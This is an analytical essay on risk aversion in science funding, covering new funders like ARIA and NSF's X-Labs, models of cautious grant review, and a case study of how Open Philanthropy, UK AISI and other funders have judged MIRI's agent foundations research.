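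Governments have adopted the FRO model. ARIA received more than 90 proposals for British FROs and chose two. In May 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, which will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent teams and pay them as they reach milestones. The first topics are scientific instruments and quantum systems, and NSF later added AI for physical systems. The teams will have substantial autonomy, and NSF expects their members and focus to change as the work proceeds. So far NSF has only made announcements about X-Labs.

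NSF's plan is smaller than some advocates wanted. *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, from rebuilding.tech, called for 20 laboratories at $10–50 million a year each. The NSF plan averages $150 million a year, enough for three to 15 such laboratories.

Larger changes may follow. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), published in July, says that incentives in American science "reward conformity over bold inquiry". The journalist Collins (2026) reports in *White House wants to shift billions of dollars of research funding away* that the plan would move money from consensus peer review to individual scientists and AI, and warns that this could damage the credibility of American science. NSF has announced plans for programmes in response, but these have no results yet. Private donors are also still founding new organisations, such as Episteme, whose billionaire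 backers want to free research from bureaucracy. Rogers (2026) writes in *Bell Labs 2.0?* that history suggests this will be difficult.

### Accountability, networks and scale

The economist Pierre Azoulay, whose research on HHMI and NIH is some of the best evidence for reform, is sceptical of X-Labs. In a 2026 essay in *Science*, he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but argues that independent institutes can also develop rigid hierarchies and concentrate power among a few people. Grants let scientists move between institutions and apply to more than one funder, and they pay for much of graduate students' training.

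The Federation of American Scientists replies that X-Labs will take only about 2% of NSF's research budget, from a directorate that Congress created for such experiments. It also says each laboratory should close when its work is done, and it wants NSF to publish what it funded and the results instead of approving every step. That would be reasonable if NSF also published the failures. The milestones help less than they seem to, because a team that negotiates its own milestones has a reason to choose ones it can reach.

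ARIA answers to Parliament, and the National Audit Office audits its accounts. ARIA reports a clean result, but the audit doesn't assess whether the research was worth funding. The campaign organisation ETC Group argues that ARIA's solar geoengineering experiments defy international moratoria. ARIA's ethics committee reviews its programmes, but met only twice in 2025–26. Members of the House of Lords have pressed ARIA about its American partners. Its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, replied that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

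GAO raised concerns about duplicated research at ARPA-H, NIH and other health agencies in *Actions Needed to Adopt Collaboration Practices to Address Research Duplication* (2024). ARPA-H was created to support research that other funders won't, so it needs to know what they are supporting. ARPA-H responded that it checks for overlap before and after it launches a programme, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H behind on efforts to prevent duplicative research, GAO says*.

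The new funders also have many people in common. Collison co-founded Fast Grants, helped found Arc and advises ARIA. Convergent Research runs American FROs and helps ARIA set up British ones. This overlap can help good ideas spread quickly, but it can also give the funders the same blind spots, and an applicant rejected by one funder may meet the same opinions at the next. ARIA says in its defence that it recruits its partners through open, worldwide competitions.

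Open competition has not spread ARIA's money widely across the UK. London and the East of England, which includes Cambridge, received 59% of the research funding it awarded in 2025–26, and the North East received 0.7%. Only three of the eight programmes it launched met its target for geographical diversity in the early stages, though ARIA calls the shortfalls marginal. The money did reach beyond universities, which received 38% of it, and most of the funding for companies went to small and medium-sized ones. A quick or informal process may favour established scientists even more, since an application that takes half an hour to complete gives the funder little to judge except the applicant's record.

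These funders are all small compared with the system they are meant to improve. ARPA-H is by far the largest, and its budget is about 3% of NIH's. The administration has asked Congress to cut that budget to $945 million for 2027, though Congress rejected the same request for 2026. Supporters argue that small funders matter mainly as experiments for large ones to copy, as NSF copied the FRO. But NSF committed its $1.5 billion based on a few early successes, before anyone had compared FROs with ordinary grants for the same work.

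## Is risk-averse selection a bias or a sensible policy?

Many people who start new science funders believe established funders are too cautious. NIH's renewal records do suggest that panels penalise risk, but the penalty is a mistake only if a funder could get better science without it.

### Why a large funder can ignore risk

A funder that supports many independent projects can absorb the failure of any one of them, an argument that Azoulay and Greenblatt credit to a 1970 paper on public investment by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough. A funder that backs 100 of them is almost certain to get at least one:

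1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A funder that backs only five has a 23% chance. Funding more projects also makes the total value of the results more predictable. In the earlier example, the risky project has a 10% chance of a result worth 100, and the safe one has a 90% chance of a result worth 10. The risky project has a slightly higher expected value, but someone with a single grant to give might sensibly choose the safe one. NIH, however, makes about 8,000 research project awards a year. If it gave them all to independent risky projects, the chance of a lower total than from safe ones would be well below 1%.

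The portfolio argument justifies ignoring the spread of outcomes, but not a low expected value. If a breakthrough is worth 100, a project with a 5% chance of one is worth 5, and a certain result worth 6 is better however many projects the funder backs. The projects also have to be independent for the risk to average out. With 100 projects that each have a 10% chance of a breakthrough worth 100, the standard deviation of the average result is 3 if they are independent, but about 10 if each pair has a correlation of 0.1. Finally, the people who make the decisions are responsible for only part of the portfolio. If a panel's choices lead to ten independent grants with a 5% chance each, there is a 60% chance that none produces a breakthrough.

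A funder indifferent to risk would choose riskier projects only if they offered better results on average. Investors in financial markets demand a higher return for taking risks, but nothing guarantees a higher return from riskier research. Azoulay and Greenblatt assume that riskier projects tend to have more important results, while acknowledging that the evidence is limited. Some important projects, such as the Human Genome Project, were very likely to succeed.

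*Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) found that risky strategies were rare, but more common in highly cited papers and in papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry than in papers generally. But prize winners are people whose risks succeeded, so their choices are weak evidence of the average return on risk. The study also found that scientists avoided most risky opportunities, yet took more risk than they would have if they only wanted to maximise citations.

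### Discounting uncertain judgements

A reviewer who cares only about expected value may still have a good reason to mark some risky proposals down. The reviewer has a prior belief about how good such proposals usually are and an impression, or signal, of the one at hand. If both the quality of proposals and the errors in impressions follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

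estimate = (prior variance × signal + noise variance × prior mean) / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance is how much proposals differ in quality, and the noise variance is how much impressions of them err. Suppose proposals have an average value of 4 and a variance of 1, and one proposal gives an impression of 8. If the noise variance is 1, the best estimate of its value is 6. If the proposal is harder to judge, with a noise variance of 3, the best estimate is 5. A funder that took impressions at face value would mostly fund proposals it had overrated.

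This reasoning supports a narrower penalty than it first seems to, because the discount pulls estimates toward the average from both sides. An impression of 2 becomes an estimate of 3 if the noise variance is 1, and 3.5 if it is 3, so a weak-looking proposal benefits from being hard to judge. Proposals that are harder to judge should therefore get the same average score as others, but with less spread. In Boudreau and colleagues' experiment, the most novel proposals got lower scores on average after adjustment, and the spread was about the same. Simple discounting doesn't explain that result, so unless the reviewers reported their raw impressions, they must also have disliked very novel proposals or believed that they were worse on average.

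The discount also shrinks if the proposals vary more in quality. With a prior variance of 3 and a noise variance of 3, an impression of 8 again leads to an estimate of 6. A new field may contain both very good and very bad ideas, so reviewers should give a strong impression more weight there than in a settled field where proposals are just as hard to judge.

### Why rewarding failure is costly

A project can fail because a scientist took a risk or did little work. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) model this problem, which Manso had earlier studied in business. Each scientist privately chooses how much risk to take, *r*, and how hard to work, *e*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Colleagues see only the results, and the scientific community decides how to reward them. Scientists dislike effort and prefer a steady income to an uncertain one.

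In the main numerical example, a project has a probability of *e*(1 − *r*) of producing something publishable, and a publishable result is worth *r* on average. Expected output is therefore:

*e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)

Output peaks at 0.25, when scientists work as hard as possible and take a risk of one-half. If colleagues could see effort, they would reward everyone who worked hard equally, whatever the result, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. But colleagues cannot see effort, so equal rewards would leave scientists with no reason to work. The community therefore has to reward publishable results more, which penalises risky projects because they more often produce nothing.

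Much larger rewards for major discoveries could restore the incentive to take risks, but would leave many scientists with little to live on. The reward scheme that scientists like best produces an output of about 0.203, which is 19% below the maximum.

The model explains why scientists might choose a cautious system, but not why the public should want one. A planner who cared mainly about scientific output could get the full 0.25 at the scientists' expense. Some scientists might then leave research, a possibility that Gross and Bergstrom mention but don't explore. In the model, the distortion disappears if effort is visible, even when risk is not. One possible remedy is therefore for funders to inspect the work closely, which would let them forgive failure but would take up experts' time.

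Gross and Bergstrom treat all scientists as identical and give each a single project. Real scientists can combine safe and risky projects and often salvage something useful from a failure. Their proof that caution results covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication and nothing else, though a second example, in which effort also improves the published results, gives a similar result.

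If panels penalise failure because it might be a sign of idleness, they should be more forgiving when the applicant had announced the risk in advance. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data on NIH renewals, announced changes of direction carried about the same penalty as unannounced ones. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because changing direction is not the same as failing.

### Accountability and optimistic applicants

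Public funders also have to show results. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that officials who answer to politicians may feel pressure to report steady success rather than many failures and an occasional triumph. If a run of failures would lead Congress to cut NIH's budget, some caution now could protect research later. But the pressure depends partly on what funders promise. An agency that had forecast only five breakthroughs from 100 projects could present the 95 failures as the expected result.

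Applicants tend to overrate their own ideas, which is another reason for caution. Azoulay and Greenblatt support this by citing a study of the benefits researchers assumed when planning cancer trials. If projects that applicants give a 30% chance of success succeed 10% of the time, reviewers should use 10%. But applicants with safe projects may exaggerate too. A panel that corrects the forecast and then deducts more points because the project is risky counts the same doubt twice.

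### What failures teach and what exploration is worth

A failed project can be useful to other researchers. If one laboratory reports that a method does not work, others can avoid trying it. A funder should count that saving, even though the first laboratory gains nothing from it. But others benefit only if the failure is informative and made public. A badly run experiment teaches them little, and Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that failed projects often go unpublished.

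The prospect of learning from others can also make scientists too cautious. Suppose a new method costs 3 to test and, if it works as expected, is worth 1 to each of ten laboratories. The total benefit would be 10, but no laboratory would pay for the test alone. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) found behaviour consistent with this kind of free-riding when participants in an experiment could learn from each other's choices. They also found some "lonely pioneers", who explored when others did not.

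*Strategic Exploration for Innovation* (Li, 2021) uses a theoretical model to show that sharing knowledge can also reduce free-riding substantially, because it speeds up discovery and so makes further exploration more attractive. Free-riding gives a funder a reason to pay for exploration, but the subsidy needed depends on whether sharing knowledge does more to encourage free-riding or to reduce it.

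Manso's model showed that exploration can also be worthwhile over a long period when the familiar method is the better bet at first. A panel that correctly expects a new method to do worse in its first trial could therefore still be wrong to reject it, provided someone will fund the follow-up. Laboratories that manage their own resources seem to understand this. *Exploit or Explore?* examines how a group of large scientific laboratories divided resources among projects and estimates that they explored extensively.

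Reformers also argue that public money should go to risky research because companies already fund safe research. Azoulay and Greenblatt say that governments can bear risks too large for private industry, and that companies have been investing less in science. But companies fund research whose results they can sell, even when it is risky. A drug company may spend heavily on a trial that will probably fail, while no company would profit from a dependable long-term study of diet. The argument therefore supports public funding for research whose results can't be sold, whether it is risky or safe.

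Other funders may also support some of what NIH turns down. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite Jacob and Lefgren, who estimated that an NIH grant led to only about one additional publication over five years, partly because unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. This other funding would limit the damage from NIH's caution if it came from bolder funders. But NIH provided nearly two-thirds of public and philanthropic money for American biomedical research in 2012, and scientists who have adapted their ideas to suit NIH may send the same cautious proposals to other funders.

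### Stanford on unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks caution has a drawback that scientists cannot easily see. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, Stanford (2015) argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to an accepted theory, even when the evidence of the time supported those alternatives reasonably well. If today's scientists are no more imaginative, current theories probably have good rivals that nobody has thought of.

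Stanford argues that modern institutions have made this problem worse. Until the mid-19th century, most researchers were amateurs who relied on their own wealth or a patron's. Some patrons imposed restrictions, but these varied between researchers. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' opinion of their work, and since the Second World War they have increasingly needed their colleagues' approval before starting it. Large collaborations can also depart from orthodoxy only as far as their most cautious member will accept.

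Some of Stanford's evidence comes from journals, including a 1977 experiment by Mahoney in which reviewers rated a manuscript's methods higher when its conclusions agreed with their own presumed views. Prior doubts can justify scepticism about a surprising conclusion, but they are a weaker reason to mark down the methods. Stanford also quotes officials, since rejected applicants can be expected to complain. Raynard Kington, then NIH's acting director, said in 2009 that the system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research". His admission is more credible than an applicant's complaint, but it doesn't show how much good work NIH missed.

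The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith reply that scientific communities are now larger and better connected, so they may consider more alternatives even if individuals do not. Stanford answers that good communication can also lead a community to agree on the wrong theory too soon. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* disputes the historical premise, arguing that the record does not show that plausible unconceived alternatives exist in particular fields.

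Stanford concedes that funding more work that experts consider misguided would almost certainly mean funding more work that achieves nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on whether scientific realism is correct, that is, whether the best current theories are at least approximately true. If they are, there is less need to look for radical alternatives. Dellsén, in *Should Scientific Realists Embrace Theoretical Conservatism?*, questions whether realists should draw that conclusion. Even a correct theory gains support when scientists develop serious rivals that then fail. In any case, Stanford's argument concerns novel theories, and a novel theory can be cheap and safe to test.

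### Simulations of exploration

Scientists may explore too little even without grant panels. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman 2016) simulated scientists choosing their own research freely, like gamblers choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The community was inefficient, and in some situations outside encouragement for unpopular, risky work improved the results. Stanford, by contrast, thinks the amateurs' freedom produced variety. Both accounts can be right if the amateurs followed their curiosity while the simulated scientists pursued success.

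Bedessem (2019), in *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research*, distinguishes internal sources of conservatism from external ones such as peer review and economic pressure. If some of the caution is internal, abolishing review panels would not remove it. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) models how caution could spread as successful laboratories pass on their approach. In the model, raising the rewards for risky successes made risk-taking more likely to spread, but the paper leaves open how anyone would identify which successes had been risky.

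Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to such a simulation. Each square on a grid represents a research project, with similar projects close together, and the square's height represents the importance of the project's results. Scientists with grants finish a project in two to seven years and then propose the most important one next to it. Completing a project uses up its value. A major discovery also lowers the value of similar projects and opens a promising new area elsewhere on the grid.

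Avin compared several ways of choosing projects from a grid of possible research over 50 simulated years. In the model, peer review picks the most important proposals, but only from those within two squares of earlier work, because reviewers cannot judge anything less familiar. A lottery picks from all proposals at random. A mixed system awards half the grants by peer review and the other half by lottery among unfamiliar projects. On grids of at least 100 by 100 squares, the lottery and the mixed system produced more valuable science than peer review. When reviewers could judge proposals four or five squares away, the mixed system still beat peer review, but the lottery no longer did.

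The lottery's success depends partly on who enters the field. In Avin's model, a newcomer with a randomly placed project replaces each scientist who loses funding, so a lottery constantly brings in unfamiliar ideas. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objects that most newcomers train in existing laboratories, and that scientists don't leave a field after one rejection. Sakamoto changed these assumptions and added baseline funding, a small sum for every scientist. In many situations, peer review then worked better with baseline funding than with a lottery. Both models support giving out some money without peer review, but by different methods.

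Avin also assumes that all scientists are equally able, which removes one of the main reasons for having reviewers. Michael Polanyi defended peer review in 1962 as a way to keep out "cranks and dabblers", even if it meant losing an occasional original project. Donald Gillies replies that losing rare, highly original work does more harm than funding some implausible projects. Avin's simulation cannot settle that dispute because it leaves out differences in ability. Settling it requires evidence about how many rejected proposals are good and how much the best of them would achieve.

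### Observations that would separate bias from good policy

The table lists findings that would suggest a funder is too cautious and the evidence available for each.

| Sign of excessive caution | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Risky grants that only just won funding do better than safe ones that only just won | Missing. The patent-citation test compares averages for all renewed grants |
| Proposals that a panel would have rejected do as well as its own choices when funded at random | Missing. Lottery trials have not yet shown how the research turned out |
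| Reviewers give riskier projects worse scores than safe ones with the same expected value | A registered trial has published no results |
| Risky projects succeed more often than reviewers predicted | Missing, because a single overall score does not record a prediction |
| Panels penalise announced risks as much as unannounced ones | Found for changes of direction in NIH renewals |
| Panels penalise risk more where they know less | Found for new investigators, but careful inference could produce the same pattern |

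Two of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. If funders collected and kept separate estimates of a project's value and its probability of success, as Stephan and Franzoni recommend, they could later check whether projects given a 10% chance succeeded about 10% of the time.

Funding some rejected proposals at random would be more informative, since it would show what panels miss, but breakthroughs are rare, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of the projects just above a panel's cut-off lead to a breakthrough, and 4% of the risky ones just below it would if funded. A funder would need about 1,140 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NIH makes enough awards to run such a trial, but a foundation that makes 50 grants a year would need more than 40 years.

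## How funders of AI safety research have judged agent foundations

The evidence on cautious funding comes mostly from established fields, where reviewers broadly agree on what good work looks like. They have no such agreement about agent foundations, a small branch of AI safety research. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to study what agents are and how they reason, in the hope of making advanced AI safe. A few private and public funders have had to decide whether to fund this work, and one published an unusually full account of its reasoning.

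### Why the field is hard to referee

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 1962 that a mature science rests on a paradigm, an accepted achievement that gives researchers problems to solve, methods for solving them and a standard for judging the results. A field without one is preparadigmatic. Kuhn's examples include early 18th-century research on electricity, when almost every leading experimenter had a different view of what electricity was. Researchers at that stage disagree about which problems matter, so a referee from one school may see no value in competent work from another. Some fields never find a paradigm, so calling a field preparadigmatic does not imply that it is promising.

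One problem in agent foundations is how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. For example, no computer could calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, so a sensible person would give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow that answer, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms and 0 to anything that contradicts them. The digits of π follow from its definition, so the probability has to be 0 or 1, even though nobody knows which. The theory describes a reasoner with unlimited time to work out consequences, but a real AI system has limited time and may need to judge what another program will do before running it.

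In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, proposed a solution called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a contract on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices must not allow any trader with an efficiently computable strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose contracts that particular digits of π are 7s kept selling for 0.20. If a tenth of those digits are 7s, a trader who sold every contract would gain an average of 0.10 on each, and the total profit would grow without limit. The prices must therefore move toward 0.10.

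A referee can check the proof that an algorithm meets this condition, but it is much harder to judge whether the condition is a good definition of reasoning, or whether it would help make any AI system safe. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. According to the essay *Agent foundations*, researchers in the field are trying to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods, but are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Critics compare the field with string theory, because neither makes predictions that anyone can currently test. Such research has low legibility, meaning an outsider such as a grantmaker can't easily see what it is for or whether it is succeeding.

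### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013. In 2016, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, considered MIRI for a large grant. It found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate, so it organised an extensive review.

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, since a large grant would have paid for more people like them. Four results concerned probabilities for unproved statements, and the other concerned how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Three were finished papers, one was a draft, and logical induction was so new that MIRI presented it in person.

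Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each written paper. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential at the time, so none of these eight saw it, and Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, reviewed it instead. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda could make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

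The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper on self-reference was an exception. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done the work. The draft got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisers also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

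Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI's research was useful, so it decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, partly because it was uncertain of its own assessment, which few people were clearly qualified to make. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values, wanted more variety among approaches to AI safety, and expected MIRI to get less money than most groups from traditional sources. MIRI's unusual approach therefore counted in its favour, and Open Philanthropy's reason for withholding the larger grant was doubt about the research's usefulness, not a penalty for novelty or risk.

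### How much the reviews revealed

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, and that this would be so whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews told Open Philanthropy little. Suppose a funder starts with a 20% belief that a group has made real progress. A typical reviewer would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it had, and 95% of the time if it hadn't. After one unimpressed review, the funder's belief should be:

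(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

An enthusiastic review would count for much more:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.5

But the funder has to consider all the reviews, not just the enthusiastic one. If ten independent reviewers read the work and exactly one is impressed, the funder's belief should fall slightly, to about 18%.

MIRI correctly predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, but any group with weak research could have made the same prediction and been right. Open Philanthropy went ahead with the reviews because it saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

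Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the work's potential better. But people who find a topic promising are also more likely to keep thinking about it, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI in the past. In Boudreau and colleagues' medical competition, specialists were harsher than others on proposals close to their own work. That experiment needed 142 reviewers, far more than Open Philanthropy could have found for agent foundations.

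### One enthusiastic review and $3.75 million

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It cited a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

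Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' opinions, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that ranked applicants by average score could not have acted on the difference between those two judgments. The decision resembles a golden ticket, except that the reviewer had no power to award the money. Wang found that one reviewer's enthusiasm added little to the average, but that finding was about ordinary conference reviewers. Open Philanthropy gave weight to this reviewer because of the reviewer's exceptional reputation.

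According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant was $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI cautiously estimated it could use. MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. Even so, the annual amount was within $250,000 of what Open Philanthropy had decided against giving a year earlier.

Later grants depended less on technical reviews. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, but based the amount on a committee's combined judgements. In 2020 it added $7,703,750, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million. Only part of that total paid for agent foundations, because MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017.

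### Why MIRI closed the team

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the engineering-heavy research had largely failed. In 2023 they made policy and public communication their priority, to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem in time without such a halt.

MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024. Its leaders had considered redirecting the team's research or sponsoring it as an independent group, but they no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. The split doesn't confirm the 2016 verdict, since MIRI was pessimistic about technical alignment research in general, largely because it thought little time was left. One MIRI employee has since called the team a clear success in its day and credited it with ideas now basic to discussions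 of agency. Still, other funders can hardly be expected to have more confidence in the programme than MIRI, which created it.

The closure also left the researchers without an employer. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied for funding for several of them but received fairly little. Many of the researchers now apply for grants individually.

### Who funds the work in 2025 and 2026

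Open Philanthropy remained the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety but discouraged proposals on agent foundations. Its *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to its call for technical AI safety proposals, covers 21 research areas and marks some as having a high bar, including foundational research on agency. Open Philanthropy said this research had historically had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It added that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misdirected ones, and urged applicants who were considering another area to choose that area instead.

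Open Philanthropy was open to some theoretical work. One of its favourite topics for theorists was how to estimate the probability that a neural network will misbehave in very rare cases. Researchers can test a method for this on events just common enough to measure directly. But applicants with an entirely new approach to aligning superintelligent AI had to make a strong case that its central problems were tractable. This requirement resembles the demand for preliminary data in biomedicine, and may be harder to meet, because a new theory may have no equivalent of a pilot experiment.

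Transformer, an AI publication that Open Philanthropy funds, estimated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Open Philanthropy had also funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The article did not give a separate figure for agent foundations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of public, private and philanthropic partners. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The success rate was at most 7.5%, well below NIH's 13.0%. The £27 million budget averages £450,000 a project. AISI assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, so a proposal had to look useful and feasible as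 well as new.

Some of the theory that UK AISI wants to fund is close to agent foundations. AISI's *Learning Theory* cites the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (Open Philanthropy reviewed one of her drafts in 2016). It asks for mathematical guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced AI, instead of idealised agents that no computer could run. A theorist who can connect an idea to existing systems has a better chance of AISI funding than one who is still working out the basic definitions.

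AISI's terms also suit established institutions better than individuals. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that researchers must be based at a university, non-profit or company, and that AISI normally pays monthly in arrears against reports on milestones. The former MIRI researchers would each need a host and a plan with milestones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that the 2025 grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

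The clearest recent support for agent foundations comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises donors, mainly the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants. The table shows the ones for people and groups who work on agent foundations or closely related theory.

| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
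|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| AFFINE, technical research | $165,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | $140,000 |
| AFFINE, algorithm design | $79,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 |

The total is about 5% of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) calculates that 86% of the money went to AI, so these grants make up roughly 6% of the AI funding. Only AFFINE has "agent foundations" in its name, and the total depends on which other groups count. Adding the Topos Institute, which does applied mathematics, and Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, would raise the total to about $2.2 million. MIRI was recommended for $1.607 million, but that figure does not belong in the table because MIRI now works mainly on policy and communication.

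The fund's selection method gives unusual projects a better chance than a simple average would. Twelve evaluators estimated the value of giving each applicant more money, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each evaluator. One group of three evaluators recommended most of the money for AFFINE's algorithm design, while the two other groups recommended none. The method still depends on a small circle of experts. Two of the evaluators, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, although their group recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's total.

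For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million and to announce its recommendations during the autumn.

Individuals with speculative ideas used to rely on the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, averaging about $42,000 and totaling just under $35 million. Its managers decided to close it in 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing head explains that grants to individuals and other unusual recipients had taken up disproportionate time and created legal risks, which increasingly affected what he was willing to consider. He also thinks that full-time grantmakers rarely develop enough expertise to back promising ideas that others overlook. Both problems make it harder to fund researchers like those who left MIRI, though neither comes from a dislike of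 novelty or risk.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that lets several funders share evaluators. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Another $0.9 million will help start the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, which runs it, promises to tolerate failure and expects most grants to produce little. Typical grants will be under $150,000. The fund puts particular emphasis on helping people start organisations, so it may suit a new agent foundations organisation better than a theorist who wants to work alone for several years.

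### Wentworth's argument that funding selects for easy problems

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thinks the problem goes beyond funders' stated preferences. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argues that most of the field resembles a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice works on a hard problem, correctly realises after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob chooses an easier problem and soon has modest but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes AI safer.

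A funder can cause this shift without preferring easy problems. Suppose 50 researchers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Every two years, funders renew only the grants of people with visible results, who are 20% of those working on the hard problem and 80% of those working on the easy one. After three rounds, about 26 people still work on the easy problem and probably nobody on the hard one. Researchers who foresee this, like the scientist in Manso's model, will choose the easy problem from the start.

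Funding is only part of Wentworth's explanation. He also thinks researchers avoid hard problems when they cannot see how to begin, and that AI companies favour theories of safety that let them continue building. He mainly blames recruitment through university clubs, and wants the field to attract people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. If he is right that most newcomers could not make progress on the hardest problems, giving them longer grants would achieve little.

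### The replies

In a review posted below Wentworth's essay, one critic calls much of what Wentworth describes "correct prioritization by tractability". A sensible funder could, for example, prefer Bob's easy problem to Alice's hard one. Suppose solving Alice's problem is worth 100 and a grant has a 1% chance of solving it, while solving Bob's is worth 5 and the chance is 40%. Alice's grant is then worth 1 and Bob's is worth 2. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but he disagrees with the critic about their value. If solving Bob's problem is worth only 1, his grant is worth 0.4 and Alice's is better.

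Tractability is therefore a sound criterion, but funders can use it only if they can estimate both the chance of progress and the value of the result. Visible output is a poor guide to either in a field with no agreed problems. Open Philanthropy judged agency research insufficiently tractable while admitting that it might not be able to recognise a good proposal. Past lack of progress lowers the odds that the next proposal will succeed, but by less if that proposal takes a different approach.

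The same critic points out that most work in many fields is poor but a few people still do good research, so Wentworth may be holding AI safety to an unusually high standard. Another reviewer finds the essay's account of selection insightful, but thinks researchers with good taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

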